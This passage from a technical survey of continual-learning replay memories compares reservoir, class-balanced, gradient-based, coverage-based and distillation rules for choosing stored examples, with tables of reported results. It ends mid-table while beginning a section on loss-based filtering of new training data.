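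Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, measured forgetting on a stream of 35,072 photos showing 70 kinds of object, some far more common than others. The network replayed from a plain reservoir of 2,000 photos. On a scale where 100 means complete forgetting, classes with more than 900 training photos scored 15 and classes with fewer than 200 scored 56. Aljundi and colleagues similarly found that a plain reservoir led to very low accuracy on handwritten-digit tasks with few examples, especially when those tasks came first and many training steps followed.

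### Storing the recent past

The simplest alternative to a reservoir is first-in-first-out storage, which keeps the last $K$ examples by replacing the oldest with each new arrival. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of 10,000 photos, a memory of 1,000 ends up with photos from only the last two classes, so replay does nothing to protect the other eight. A separate first-in-first-out queue for each class avoids this, but the learner has to know the number of classes in advance to divide up the slots. Buzzega and colleagues point out that most of the memory then stays empty until the later classes arrive.

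A recency-weighted reservoir lies between the two. The learner admits each arrival with a fixed probability $p$ and overwrites one of the $K$ slots at random. The probability that an example is in the memory after $a$ further arrivals is $p(1 - p/K)^a$, which halves about every $0.69K/p$ arrivals. Algorithm R exactly cancels this bias towards recent data by admitting the $n$th arrival with probability $K/n$ once the memory is full.

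Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, used a rule of this kind as a weak baseline, with $p = 0.5$. Their streams presented one class at a time and kept between 1% and 100% of each class's images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy with 100 memory slots was 21.7% for the recency-weighted rule and 53.7% for a plain reservoir. With 5,000 slots the two were about level, at 76.1% and 75.2%. At that size, the chance that an example is still in memory halves about every 6,900 arrivals, so much of the early data remained at the end of the stream, which was only about 17,500 images long. With 100 slots, the chance halves about every 140 arrivals.

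A reservoir is slow to store new kinds of data that appear late in the stream. After a million arrivals, a reservoir of 1,000 will store on average one of the next 1,000 examples, even if all of them belong to a class not seen before. Some designs therefore keep a recent store beside a long-term one. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, gave a language model two stores of 128-token text chunks. The recent store is a first-in-first-out buffer of 2,048 chunks, and the long-term store is a reservoir of 16,384. By default, half of the replayed chunks come from each. Every 240 steps, the program checks how much worse the model has become on earlier tasks. If the decline exceeds a target, it replays more text and takes a larger share from the reservoir.

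The recent buffer in this design covers fewer than ten of the 22,000 training steps, so most of the protection for old tasks presumably comes from the reservoir. When Khadangi removed the whole memory module, average forgetting roughly doubled over the first two tasks. But the module also includes a retrieval mechanism, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either store. *Dynamic Dual Buffer with Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Online Continual Learning* (2025) describes another two-store design, for images. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, its long-term store stayed balanced across the earlier tasks, while a plain reservoir filled up unevenly.

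### Class-balanced reservoir sampling

Chrysakis and Moens proposed a rule that keeps a random sample of each class and makes the samples as equal in size as possible. They call a class "full" if it has the most examples in the memory now or had the most at any earlier point. A full class can't take slots from other classes. The rule has four steps:

1. While there are empty slots, store everything.
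2. Once the memory is full, check whether the new example's class $c$ is a full class.
3. If it is not, store the example and evict a random example of the largest class.
4. If it is, let $m_c$ be the number of examples of class $c$ in the memory and $n_c$ the number that have arrived, including this one. With probability $m_c/n_c$, overwrite a random stored example of class $c$. Otherwise discard the new example.

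Suppose the memory has six slots and the first six arrivals are five cats and then a dog. Cats are the largest class, so they count as full. A second dog replaces a random cat, and so does a fox, which leaves three cats, two dogs and one fox. If another cat arrives, it is the sixth cat and three are in the memory, so it replaces one of them with probability 3/6. The next dog replaces a cat, which makes dogs the largest class, and the next fox replaces a dog. Each class now has two slots, which act as its own reservoir from here on.

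A rare class may have fewer examples than its equal share of $K/C$ slots. The learner then keeps all of them. Evictions to make room for another class only ever hit the largest class, and in a full memory the largest class has at least $K/C$ examples, so a class smaller than that never loses one. The slots it leaves unused go to the other classes. Nikoloutsopoulos, Koutsopoulos and Titsias (2022), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates*, illustrate this with a memory of 500 and five classes, where an equal share is 100:

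| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the stream | 158 | 5,837 | 73 | 484 | 2,105 |
| Stored by a plain reservoir | 13 | 328 | 3 | 30 | 126 |
| Stored by the class-balanced rule | 107 | 107 | 73 | 106 | 107 |

On the streams that Chrysakis and Moens built, balanced storage raised final accuracy a great deal. These are the averages over ten streams per dataset, in percent:

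| Rule for filling the memory | MNIST, 500 slots | Fashion-MNIST, 500 slots | CIFAR-10, 1,000 slots | CIFAR-100, 1,000 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-weighted, $p = 0.5$ | 37.8 | 38.9 | 52.1 | 25.8 |
| Plain reservoir | 67.9 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 28.1 |
| Class-balanced | 83.3 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 40.2 |

All three methods replayed scarce classes more often, so the gap comes from which examples each one stored. The balanced rule took about as long per batch as the plain reservoir and needed at most 0.13% more storage. Its advantage on Fashion-MNIST shrank as the memory grew, from 13 points with 100 slots to 2 points with 5,000.

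Buzzega and colleagues use a simpler version. The learner admits examples as Algorithm R does, with probability $K/n$, but evicts from the class with the most stored examples. This protects rare classes already in the memory but does little for ones that arrive late. If a class first appears after a million arrivals and the memory has 1,000 slots, each of its examples has a 0.1% chance of admission. After 500 such examples, there is again a 61% chance that the memory holds none of them. Chrysakis and Moens's rule would have stored every example until the class reached its share.

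Balancing adds little when the classes are already equally common in the stream. Buzzega and colleagues added their balanced rule to a learner with 200 memory slots and gained 0.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

### How far to balance

Equal shares are one choice on a continuous scale. Kim and colleagues set the target share of class $i$ to

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

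where $n_i$ is the number of examples of the class so far. With $\rho = 1$ the memory follows the stream, and with $\rho = 0$ all classes get equal shares. A negative $\rho$ gives rare classes more slots than common ones. For a memory of 100 and two classes with 9,900 and 100 examples, the targets are:

| $\rho$ | Slots for the common class | Slots for the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 |
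| 0.5 | 91 | 9 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −0.25 | 24 | 76 |

Kim and colleagues tested values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and found that accuracy fell gradually as $\rho$ moved away from 0 in either direction.

Nikoloutsopoulos and colleagues use the same scale and found that the best exponent varied with the dataset and the replay method. For each arrival, their program compares the results of swapping it for a stored example of each class, then makes the swap that brings the memory closest to the target shares, as measured by KL divergence. The best exponent was between −0.2 and 0.1 on MNIST and between −0.5 and −0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.5 when every stored example was equally likely to be replayed, and 0.05 when replay favoured scarce classes. A likely reason is that extra slots and extra replay both give a rare class more weight, so a learner that uses one needs less of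 the other.

The evidence for tuning the exponent is weaker than the evidence for balancing at all. Compared with equal shares, the best exponent gained 0.1 to 4.7 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and at most 1.3 points when replay favoured scarce classes. The researchers tried sixteen values and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which would produce a small gain even if the exponent made no difference.

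All of these experiments also use measures of success that favour balance. Kim and colleagues and Chrysakis and Moens test on roughly equal numbers of items from each class. Nikoloutsopoulos and colleagues ran a second test with the same imbalance as the stream, but they averaged the per-class accuracies, so a class with 10 test images counted as much as one with 1,000. A deployed model whose users mostly ask about common classes would benefit less from balancing. Kim and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. On their stream, switching from a plain reservoir to their balanced method raised F1 on rare classes from 14.5 to 34.5 and lowered it on common classes from 67.0 to 65.4. Balancing is therefore a good default when rare classes matter as much as common ones, and it seems to lower performance on common ones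 only slightly.

### Labels and meaningful classes

Balancing a memory by class requires a label for every example that might enter it, while a plain reservoir needs no labels. In CLEAR, a ten-year stream of Flickr photos, people labelled less than 0.5% of each bucket, so a learner would have had to guess the classes of the rest to balance them. Wrong labels also do more damage in a balanced memory, because an example mislabelled as a rare class is almost certain to be stored.

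Some data has several labels per example. A photo of a person holding a rare tool counts towards both classes, so evicting it to reduce the number of people photos also removes a tool photo. Kim and colleagues' method first picks a class that exceeds its target share. Among the stored photos of that class, it finds those with the fewest labels from classes at or below their targets, then evicts the one whose removal brings the whole memory closest to the target shares.

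Balancing also applies only across labeled classes. Within a class, the rule of Chrysakis and Moens keeps a uniform sample, so a rare kind of example can vanish, just as a rare class can from a plain reservoir. If the "camera" class has 100 slots and phones make up 0.5% of its photos, there is a 61% chance that none of the stored camera photos shows a phone.

Text for training language models usually has no classes. The nearest substitute is the source of the text, and the designer must choose how to divide the sources. Khadangi's stream had 10,000 training steps on general web text, 10,000 on Wikipedia articles and 2,000 on school mathematics problems. At the end of this stream, a plain reservoir would be about 9% mathematics, while one balanced by source would be one-third mathematics.

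## Scoring examples to decide which ones to store

Random storage treats all examples of a class alike, so a kind of example that is rare within its class can drop out of the memory. Scoring methods instead estimate each example's value for replay and keep the examples with the best scores. Most scores measure how an example's gradient differs from those of stored examples, how much a model fitted to the memory would learn from the example, or how well the example represents its neighbours in a feature space.

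### Gradients that point in different directions

A small training step is safe for an old example if the new and old gradients have an inner product of zero or more. This condition rules out half of the directions the new gradient could take. The directions that are safe for every old example form a cone. A learner that stores only $K$ examples checks fewer conditions, so its cone is wider and includes steps that harm examples it has discarded. Aljundi and colleagues proposed gradient-based sample selection (GSS), which stores the examples that make the cone as narrow as possible.

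With two parameters and two stored examples, the cone is easy to work out. If the angle between the two gradients is $\alpha$, the safe directions span $180° - \alpha$. Two gradients that point the same way leave 180°, as one alone would, so the second example adds nothing. Gradients 150° apart leave only 30°. With millions of parameters the size of the cone has no convenient formula, so the researchers minimise the sum of the cosines between all pairs of stored gradients instead:

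$$\min_{\mathcal{M}} \sum_{i,j \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In simulations with random vectors in 200 dimensions, the sum and the size of the cone rose and fell together. Minimising the sum is equivalent to maximising the variance of the gradient directions in the memory.

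An exact solution takes too long for large memories, so GSS also has a cheap greedy version:

1. Compute the new example's gradient and its cosine with the gradients of ten random stored examples. The score $c$ is the highest of these cosines plus 1, so it lies between 0 and 2.
2. If the memory has room, store the example together with its score.
3. If the memory is full and $c$ is 1 or more, discard the example, because at least one sampled gradient already points in a similar direction or is at a right angle to it.
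4. Otherwise pick a stored example $i$ with probability proportional to its score $C_i$, and overwrite it with probability $C_i/(C_i + c)$.

If a new example scores 0.6 and the rule picks a stored one with a score of 1.2, the swap happens with probability 1.2/1.8, or two-thirds. With one sampled example instead of ten, the score was so noisy that accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 67.3%. With very many, the rule rejected most new examples, and examples from early tasks took up too much of the memory.

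The best-known GSS result comes from a stream of five digit-classification tasks with 1,000 examples each. With 300 memory slots, the greedy version reached 82.6% accuracy and a random baseline reached 37.5%. The baseline added each new batch to the memory and then deleted examples at random to get back to 300, so unlike a reservoir, it mostly kept recent examples. With batches of ten, only about 11 of the 300 slots would still hold examples from the first four tasks at the end of the stream. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the baseline's 1,000-slot memory held 849 examples from the last task, 127 from the one before and 24 from the first three together.

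The gap is smaller in a comparison with real reservoir sampling. The researchers built five streams in which one digit task had 2,000 examples and the other four had 200 each. With 300 slots, a reservoir would store about 21 examples of each small task. Reservoir sampling averaged 69.1% accuracy, and the greedy rule averaged 78.0%. The study did not test a class-balanced reservoir, which would also have corrected the imbalance, so some of the nine-point gap may come from balance and not from the choice of examples within each class.

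GSS is also prone to storing mislabelled examples. A cat photo labelled "dog" produces a gradient roughly opposite to those of correctly labelled cats, so its cosine similarity is low and GSS may well store it. Aljundi and colleagues assume that the stream contains no such outliers.

### Surprise and learnability

Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, designed a score that separates new kinds of example from outliers. Alongside the main network, their program fits a simple Bayesian model to the memory. It is a linear model whose inputs are the features that the network computes for each example. The surprise of a new example is the negative logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the example's label. Learnability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the same label after the example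 has joined its data. The score adds the two:

$$\text{score} = \eta \cdot \text{learnability} + \text{surprise}$$

With $\eta = 1$, this is the logarithm of the factor by which the label's probability rises when the model learns from the example. Here are three cases with invented probabilities:

| New example | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
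| Typical photo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| New kind of photo | 0.05 | 0.70 | 3.00 | −0.36 | 2.64 |
| Familiar photo, wrong label | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3.00 | −2.81 | 0.18 |

Surprise alone would rank the last two equally. They differ in learnability because the memory already holds many photos like the mislabelled one, so a single contrary label barely changes the model. The test works only when the memory has similar photos. If the first phone photo in the stream has a wrong label, it can be as learnable as a correctly labelled one.

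Scoring an example takes fairly little compute, on the order of $d^2$ operations for $d$ features, because the program can update the inverse matrix it needs instead of recomputing it. To test the score by itself, Sun and colleagues took features from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, streamed them two classes at a time, and then trained a linear classifier on the memory alone. The memory contained many outliers when the score left out learnability, but adding learnability spread the stored examples over the whole dataset and gave better accuracy than reservoir sampling when the memory was very small.

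A greedy version of the rule replaces the lowest-scoring stored example whenever a new one scores sufficiently higher. At the start of a new task almost every example is surprising, so the rule evicts many old examples within a few batches. The model then has less old data to replay during the rest of the task, when forgetting is most likely. A reservoir changes more slowly. If it has 1,000 slots and has processed 4,000 examples when a task of 1,000 examples begins, new examples fill about 11% of the memory halfway through the task and 20% at the end, whereas a greedy rule could reach 20% almost at once.

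InfoRS runs reservoir sampling only on examples whose score is high enough. This keeps duplicates from taking up slots, while the random selections stay spread over the stream. InfoRS is reported to handle imbalanced streams better than plain reservoir sampling.

### Coverage in a frozen feature space

Choosing which examples to store is a form of coreset selection, which means finding a small subset that gives roughly the same training result as all the data. Three recent methods use different selection criteria. GCR picks examples whose gradients together approximate the gradient of everything seen so far. OCS scores examples by how well they represent the current batch, how much they differ from one another, and how well they agree with past tasks. BCSR solves a two-level problem in which the lower level trains a model on a sample of the candidates and the upper level adjusts each candidate's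 sampling probability so that this model does well. All three have to compute gradients or do extra training at every memory update.

In their method CARES, Shanbhag and colleagues avoid this cost by taking nothing from the model that is learning. A separate image network, already trained on the ImageNet photo collection and then frozen, turns each photo into a list of features. Two photos are similar if their lists point in similar directions. A memory update works as follows:

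1. While the model trains on a task, it replays from the existing memory. New examples go into a temporary staging pool, which reservoir sampling keeps at a fixed size.
2. At the end of the task, or of another fixed stretch of data, the program puts the old memory and the pool together as candidates.
3. It divides the $K$ slots about equally among the classes. A class with fewer candidates than its share keeps them all.
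4. Within every other class, it selects the examples that best cover the rest, and then empties the pool.

For step 4, write $\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$ for the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$, with negative values set to zero. The program looks for the set $S$ that makes this sum large:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in S}\, \big[\, s_j\, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)\,\big]$$

Each candidate adds to the sum its similarity to the stored example that represents it best, multiplied by the stored example's density weight $s_j$. This is called a facility-location objective because maximizing it resembles choosing warehouse sites close to as many customers as possible. The program builds $S$ greedily, adding at each step the example that raises the sum most.

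Suppose a class has five ordinary camera photos with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and one corrupted photo with a similarity of 0.3 to the rest, and two slots are available. Without weights, storing two ordinary photos gives $1 + 1 + 3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 = 5.0$, while storing one ordinary photo and the corrupted one gives $1 + 4 \times 0.9 + 1 = 5.6$, so plain coverage would store the corrupted photo. With a weight of 0.1 on that photo and 1 on the others, the totals become 4.73 and 4.7, so the two ordinary photos are stored instead.

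To set the weights, the program measures the distance $r_i$ from each candidate to its $\kappa$-th nearest neighbour and computes

$$s_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(r_i - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances. Isolated photos get low weights, and so do photos in very crowded regions. The number $\kappa$ is the smallest for which a random choice of $m$ photos would include one of a given photo's $\kappa$ nearest neighbours with probability at least $\gamma$. With 40 candidates, one slot and $\gamma = 0.4$, $\kappa$ is 16.

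A drawback of the weights is that a single photo of a phone among photos of stand-alone cameras is as isolated as a corrupted one, so the rule can lose the rare kinds of example that random storage within a class also tends to lose. Researchers have not settled whether typical or unusual examples are better to keep. The abstract of *Dynamic Dual Buffer with Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Online Continual Learning* describes a memory of samples that differ strongly from their cluster's centre, while its method section describes a memory of the samples closest to the centre.

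### Class balance accounts for most of the gain

Shanbhag and colleagues tested CARES in two set-ups. In the task-incremental one, which uses the 20-task CIFAR-100 stream, the memory has 100 slots, or one per class by the end. Besides a balanced stream, they used one with much rarer classes and one with wrong labels. The table gives final average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

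| Rule for filling the memory | Balanced | Imbalanced | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 59.0 ± 0.5 | 44.7 ± 0.1 | 58.8 ± 1.1 |
| Random within equal class shares | 59.5 ± 1.6 | 52.9 ± 0.4 | 59.4 ± 0.7 |
| Weighted coverage, no class shares | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 46.7 ± 1.2 | 60.7 ± 1.5 |
| Coverage within class shares, no weights | 60.0 ± 1.6 | 55.1 ± 0.4 | 61.4 ± 1.4 |
| CARES | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 54.9 ± 0.3 | 62.1 ± 1.1 |
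| BCSR | 61.6 ± 0.1 | 47.3 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.1 |

On the imbalanced stream, CARES scores 10.2 points higher than uniform storage. Random storage with equal class shares accounts for 8.2 of those points, and coverage adds about two more. The density weights don't help there, since CARES scores slightly higher without them. The paper emphasizes that CARES beats BCSR by 7.6 points on this stream, but random storage with equal class shares beats BCSR by 5.6 points without scoring any examples. On the balanced stream, the differences between the rules are about as large as the differences between runs.

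On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes and 200 slots, CARES led on all three streams. Its lead over BCSR was larger than on CIFAR-100 for the balanced stream and the one with wrong labels, but smaller for the imbalanced one. On the balanced stream, CARES scored 49.5%, against 44.1% for BCSR and 42.1% for uniform storage. The three methods scored 42.9%, 38.6% and 37.1% on the imbalanced stream, and 49.4%, 40.7% and 37.1% with wrong labels. No standard deviation was much above one point. The paper does not report random storage with equal class shares on this dataset, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from balance. Tiny-ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photos, so the frozen network had probably trained on many of these images. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings of CARES separately for each kind of stream, which may have helped it.

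### Small memories, large memories and running time

The second set-up is class-incremental, with blurred boundaries between tasks and a single pass over the data. The table shows accuracy in percent over 15 runs. Plain replay stores a random sample. DER also stores a random sample, but it saves the model's old outputs with the examples and trains the model to keep reproducing them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 slots | CIFAR-10, 2,000 slots | CIFAR-100, 200 slots | CIFAR-100, 2,000 slots | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 slots | Tiny-ImageNet, 2,000 slots |
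|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 32.6 ± 5.1 | 49.3 ± 7.5 | 11.7 ± 1.3 | 20.8 ± 1.5 | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 11.3 ± 1.5 |
| GSS | 33.8 ± 4.0 | 41.7 ± 4.6 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 16.2 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 0.4 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| DER | 38.3 ± 5.1 | 49.9 ± 7.6 | 10.7 ± 2.0 | 24.8 ± 1.6 | 4.8 ± 0.6 | 16.0 ± 1.0 |
| GCR | 42.3 ± 7.6 | 52.3 ± 7.0 | 14.9 ± 0.9 | 22.5 ± 2.0 | 6.2 ± 0.4 | 11.8 ± 1.3 |
| CARES | 40.3 ± 4.7 | 54.9 ± 6.3 | 14.3 ± 0.8 | 25.2 ± 1.4 | 6.6 ± 0.6 | 15.7 ± 0.9 |

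On all three datasets, GSS performs slightly better than plain replay with 200 memory slots but clearly worse with 2,000. One explanation is that a large random sample already contains varied gradients, so selecting for more variety fills the memory with unusual examples. The scores may also go out of date, because GSS computes them when it stores an example and the model keeps changing afterward.

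CARES leads on both CIFAR datasets with 2,000 slots. The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 are large, but an average over 15 runs is about four times as precise as a single run, so gaps of five points or more probably reflect real differences. CARES's 2.6-point lead over GCR there could still be chance. With the same number of slots, DER comes within half a point of CARES on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that changing how the model replays examples can help as much as choosing carefully which ones to store.

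With 200 slots, CARES trails GCR slightly on both CIFAR datasets. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest that when very few examples can be stored, signals from the model being trained help pick the right ones, while selecting by geometry requires more examples to capture the shape of the data. Their task-incremental results don't fit this explanation well, because CARES led on Tiny-ImageNet with only one slot per class.

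A full run of CARES on Tiny-ImageNet took 0.39 hours on one graphics card. GCR took 2.3 times as long, BCSR 6.8 times and OCS 8.8 times (about 3.4 hours). Methods such as iCaRL, which stores the examples whose average features come closest to the class average, took about as long as CARES, at 0.41 hours. iCaRL scored 60.7% on the balanced CIFAR-100 stream, within a point of CARES, but only 44.3% on the imbalanced one.

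Replacing the frozen network with two other pretrained networks, one of them CLIP, changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 by less than a point. The staging pool takes up space, however. In the task-incremental tests it held 200 examples when the memory had 100 slots, so the learner stored up to three times its official budget. With a memory of 500, enlarging the pool from 200 to 1,000 raised class-incremental accuracy only from 16.1% to 16.7% and doubled the update time. Enlarging the memory from 200 to 1,000 slots raised accuracy from 9.8% to 19.9%. Plain replay with 2,000 slots also beats every scoring method with 200 by a wide margin. Where storage is as cheap as Prabhu and colleagues found for web photos, adding slots is a better first step than scoring examples.

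### Creating examples instead of selecting them

A stored photo or sentence can carry only its own content. Dataset distillation gets around this limit by computing artificial examples that combine what many real ones would teach. One form of it, gradient matching, searches for a small set of synthetic examples whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the real data:

$$\min_{D_{\text{syn}}}\; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(D_{\text{syn}}),\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(D_{\text{real}})\big)$$

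This is difficult with text because a word cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can. GradMM alternates between adjusting the numerical representation of each word and replacing that representation with the one for the nearest real word. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces OLGA, which adapts GradMM to streams without labels.

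To avoid needing labels, the program first divides the data into groups using stored metadata or automatic clustering. A frozen language model then predicts the next word for each text. Within each group, the program picks the 100 words whose average probability is highest relative to their average over all the data, and turns those probabilities into the training target. For a group of complaints about late parcels, for example, the target might favour words such as "delivery" and "refund".

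At each step of the stream, OLGA compresses 50 arriving texts into five synthetic ones. It then combines these with the five already in memory and compresses the ten back to five, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the stream gets. Old and new texts have equal weight in the merge, so each step roughly halves the influence of earlier data. After ten steps, the first block would count for about 1/512 of the total.

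Pakdamansavoji and colleagues tested OLGA with phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on five collections of film reviews and tweets. After a single round of compression from 50 texts to five, training on the synthetic texts gave accuracy 10.2 points higher on average than training on the best set of five real texts. The gap was largest on IMDB film reviews, where accuracy was 89.5% against 72.1%. On tweets sorted by emotion, OLGA scored 56.5%, no better than selecting real texts.

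The streaming test measured accuracy over the whole stream, not only at its end. OLGA beat the strongest of the selection rules, which included reservoir sampling, by 6.6 points on average, but it tied on the tweets and lost by 4.2 points on SST-2, another set of film reviews. The test retrained the model from its original pretrained weights at each step, so it measures how well five texts summarise a stream but is weaker evidence about whether replaying them would prevent forgetting in a model that keeps changing.

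For larger batches, cutting 1,000 texts to 50 by random sampling and then distilling those to five gave 80.0% accuracy, against 80.9% for distilling all 1,000 directly, and was 30% faster. Selection alone reached 73.4%. A single distillation run still took 447 seconds, compared with 5.5 for selection. In the version with labels, random sampling in the first stage beat k-center, a rule that repeatedly picks the text farthest from those already chosen, by 86.0% to 82.1%. The most doubtful part of the design is the limit of five texts. Fifty short texts take up only a few kilobytes, so reducing them to five is worthwhile only if training on all fifty at each update takes too much computation.

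With images, a more direct approach is to create a picture that represents a whole class. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoCore, a method that averages the features of each class's real photos to get a prototype. It then adjusts the input of a pretrained image generator until the generated picture's features are close to the prototype. Penalties also keep the picture close to the stored ones from earlier tasks and to the original prototype, to prevent drift over repeated rounds of synthesis. During replay, ProtoCore adds random noise to each stored picture's features to give the classifier more varied training data.

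The results depend on how many pictures the memory holds and how long the stream is. The figures are final accuracy in percent, and PBCS is another coreset method:

| Memory per class | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | ImageNet, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real photos, chosen by BCSR | 31.5 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 5.1 |
| 20 real photos, chosen by PBCS | 36.0 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
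| ProtoCore, 1 synthetic | 18.3 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| ProtoCore, 5 synthetic | 31.2 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 9.0 |
| ProtoCore, 1 synthetic and 20 real | 37.5 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 14.2 |

Five synthetic pictures per class do about as well as 20 real photos on the shorter streams and better on the long ones. Adding one synthetic picture to 20 real photos helps far more, but ProtoCore also changes the loss that trains the network, so the gain does not come from the stored pictures alone. The method trains for 200 epochs, or full passes, on each task, so it needs all of a task's data until the task ends, which the strict online rule forbids.

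Nguyen and colleagues report that ProtoCore uses 0.26 megabytes of storage on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.2 for 20 real photos per class. That is room for roughly one small image per class, the setting with the weakest results, and five per class would need about 1.5 megabytes. ProtoCore took 6.6 hours to run and iCaRL took 0.9, which is a lot of extra computing to save about 6 megabytes. ProtoCore makes more sense where rules forbid keeping real data, though a synthetic image made from a few people's photos could still reveal something about them.

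### When the choice of examples matters little

Scoring examples helps least when the data hardly changes. In *Embracing Massive Medical Data*, Chou, Zhou and Yuille (2024) trained a network to outline organs in CT scans as the scans arrived. They measured the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. On scans from a single hospital, a first-in-first-out memory of 64 samples reached 0.822 and training on the full dataset 100 times reached 0.826, so no storage rule could have gained much.

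Chou and colleagues then streamed 16 public datasets one after another, which differed in scanners and annotation habits. First-in-first-out storage of 128 samples now scored only 0.327. Evicting one of the two most similar samples in the memory, instead of the oldest, raised the score to 0.386. Protecting from eviction the quarter of the samples on which the network was least certain raised it to 0.472, above the 0.451 of repeated training on everything. They did not test a reservoir, which would also have kept samples from the early datasets, so the benefit of scoring samples over storing them at random is unknown.

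Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, compared a score directly with random choice, in a system that adapts a language model to one person's writing. Each user has a small LoRA add-on to a shared model. The history of 100 researchers' abstracts, and of 100 shoppers' reviews, arrives in five periods ordered by date. For a request $q$ and the user's own text $a$, the program computes

$$S(q,a) = -\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}$$

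Here $p_{\text{base}}$ and $p_{\text{user}}$ are the probabilities that the shared model gives to the text without and with the user's add-on. The first term is high for texts that the add-on has not yet learned, and the second is high for fluent ones. The program uses the top 30% of each period's texts to train the add-on, then recomputes the scores and keeps the 50 highest-scoring texts in a memory.

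Choosing training examples by this score helped a little on abstracts. Word overlap with the user's real text (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1) was 0.324 when training on the top 30%, 0.312 on a random 30% and 0.300 on everything. On reviews the three values were almost the same, at 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309. The novelty term seems unnecessary, because ranking by $p_{\text{base}}$ alone gave nearly the same results.

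The rule for choosing which texts to keep mattered less. In a test on 20 researchers, keeping the highest-scoring texts gave 0.350, and picking in turn from each cluster of similar texts gave 0.346. Random choice and a rule that favours the clusters with the highest average scores both gave 0.345. Halving the memory to 25 texts had a larger effect than changing the rule, lowering the result to 0.338. The gap between the best rule and random choice widened to 0.016 when Kim and Kim switched off a filter that ignores stored texts unrelated to the request.

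This is weaker evidence against scoring than it looks, because the random rule chose only among texts that had already passed the 30% cut. Scoring had therefore done most of the selection before the comparison began. The system also looks up relevant texts in its memory when it writes an answer, rather than training on them. A poorly chosen text does little harm if the filter skips it, whereas replay would train the model on it repeatedly.

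## Filtering new data before it changes the model

Rules for filling a memory determine which past examples a learner can revisit, but the developer must first decide whether to train on an arriving example at all. This decision is a central problem in continual pretraining, where a developer further trains a pretrained language model on large amounts of new text, such as medical papers.

### Loss and perplexity as filters

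The model's current loss on a new example is the score that takes the least compute. For text, researchers usually report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

Low perplexity suggests that the model has little left to learn from a document. High perplexity is harder to interpret. The document may contain something new, such as the results of a recent drug trial. It may be unpredictable for any model, like a list of serial numbers. Or it may be wrong or corrupt, like a badly scanned page.

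A filter that keeps the examples with the highest loss also keeps mislabeled ones. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) gave 10% of the photos in CIFAR-100 random labels and compared rules for choosing training examples. Training in random order reached 50% accuracy, while training on the examples with the highest loss reached 4%.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, found the same tendency when they trained language models to follow instructions. They replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other prompts and kept the highest-loss half of each batch. They report that 43.6% of the kept examples were corrupted. That can't be right as an average, because half of a batch that is 20% corrupted can be at most 40% corrupted, but the direction matches the photo result.

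### Reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues separate these cases by subtracting the loss that the model could not easily remove. They set aside some held-out data, train a second model on it, and score each new example by its reducible loss:

$$\text{reducible loss} = \underbrace{L[y \mid x;\, D_t]}_{\text{current model}} - \underbrace{L[y \mid x;\, D_{\text{ho}}]}_{\text{held-out model}}$$

Here $D_t$ is the data that the current model has trained on so far, and $D_{\text{ho}}$ is the held-out data. Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The probabilities below are invented:

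| New photo | Current model | Held-out model | Current loss | Held-out loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
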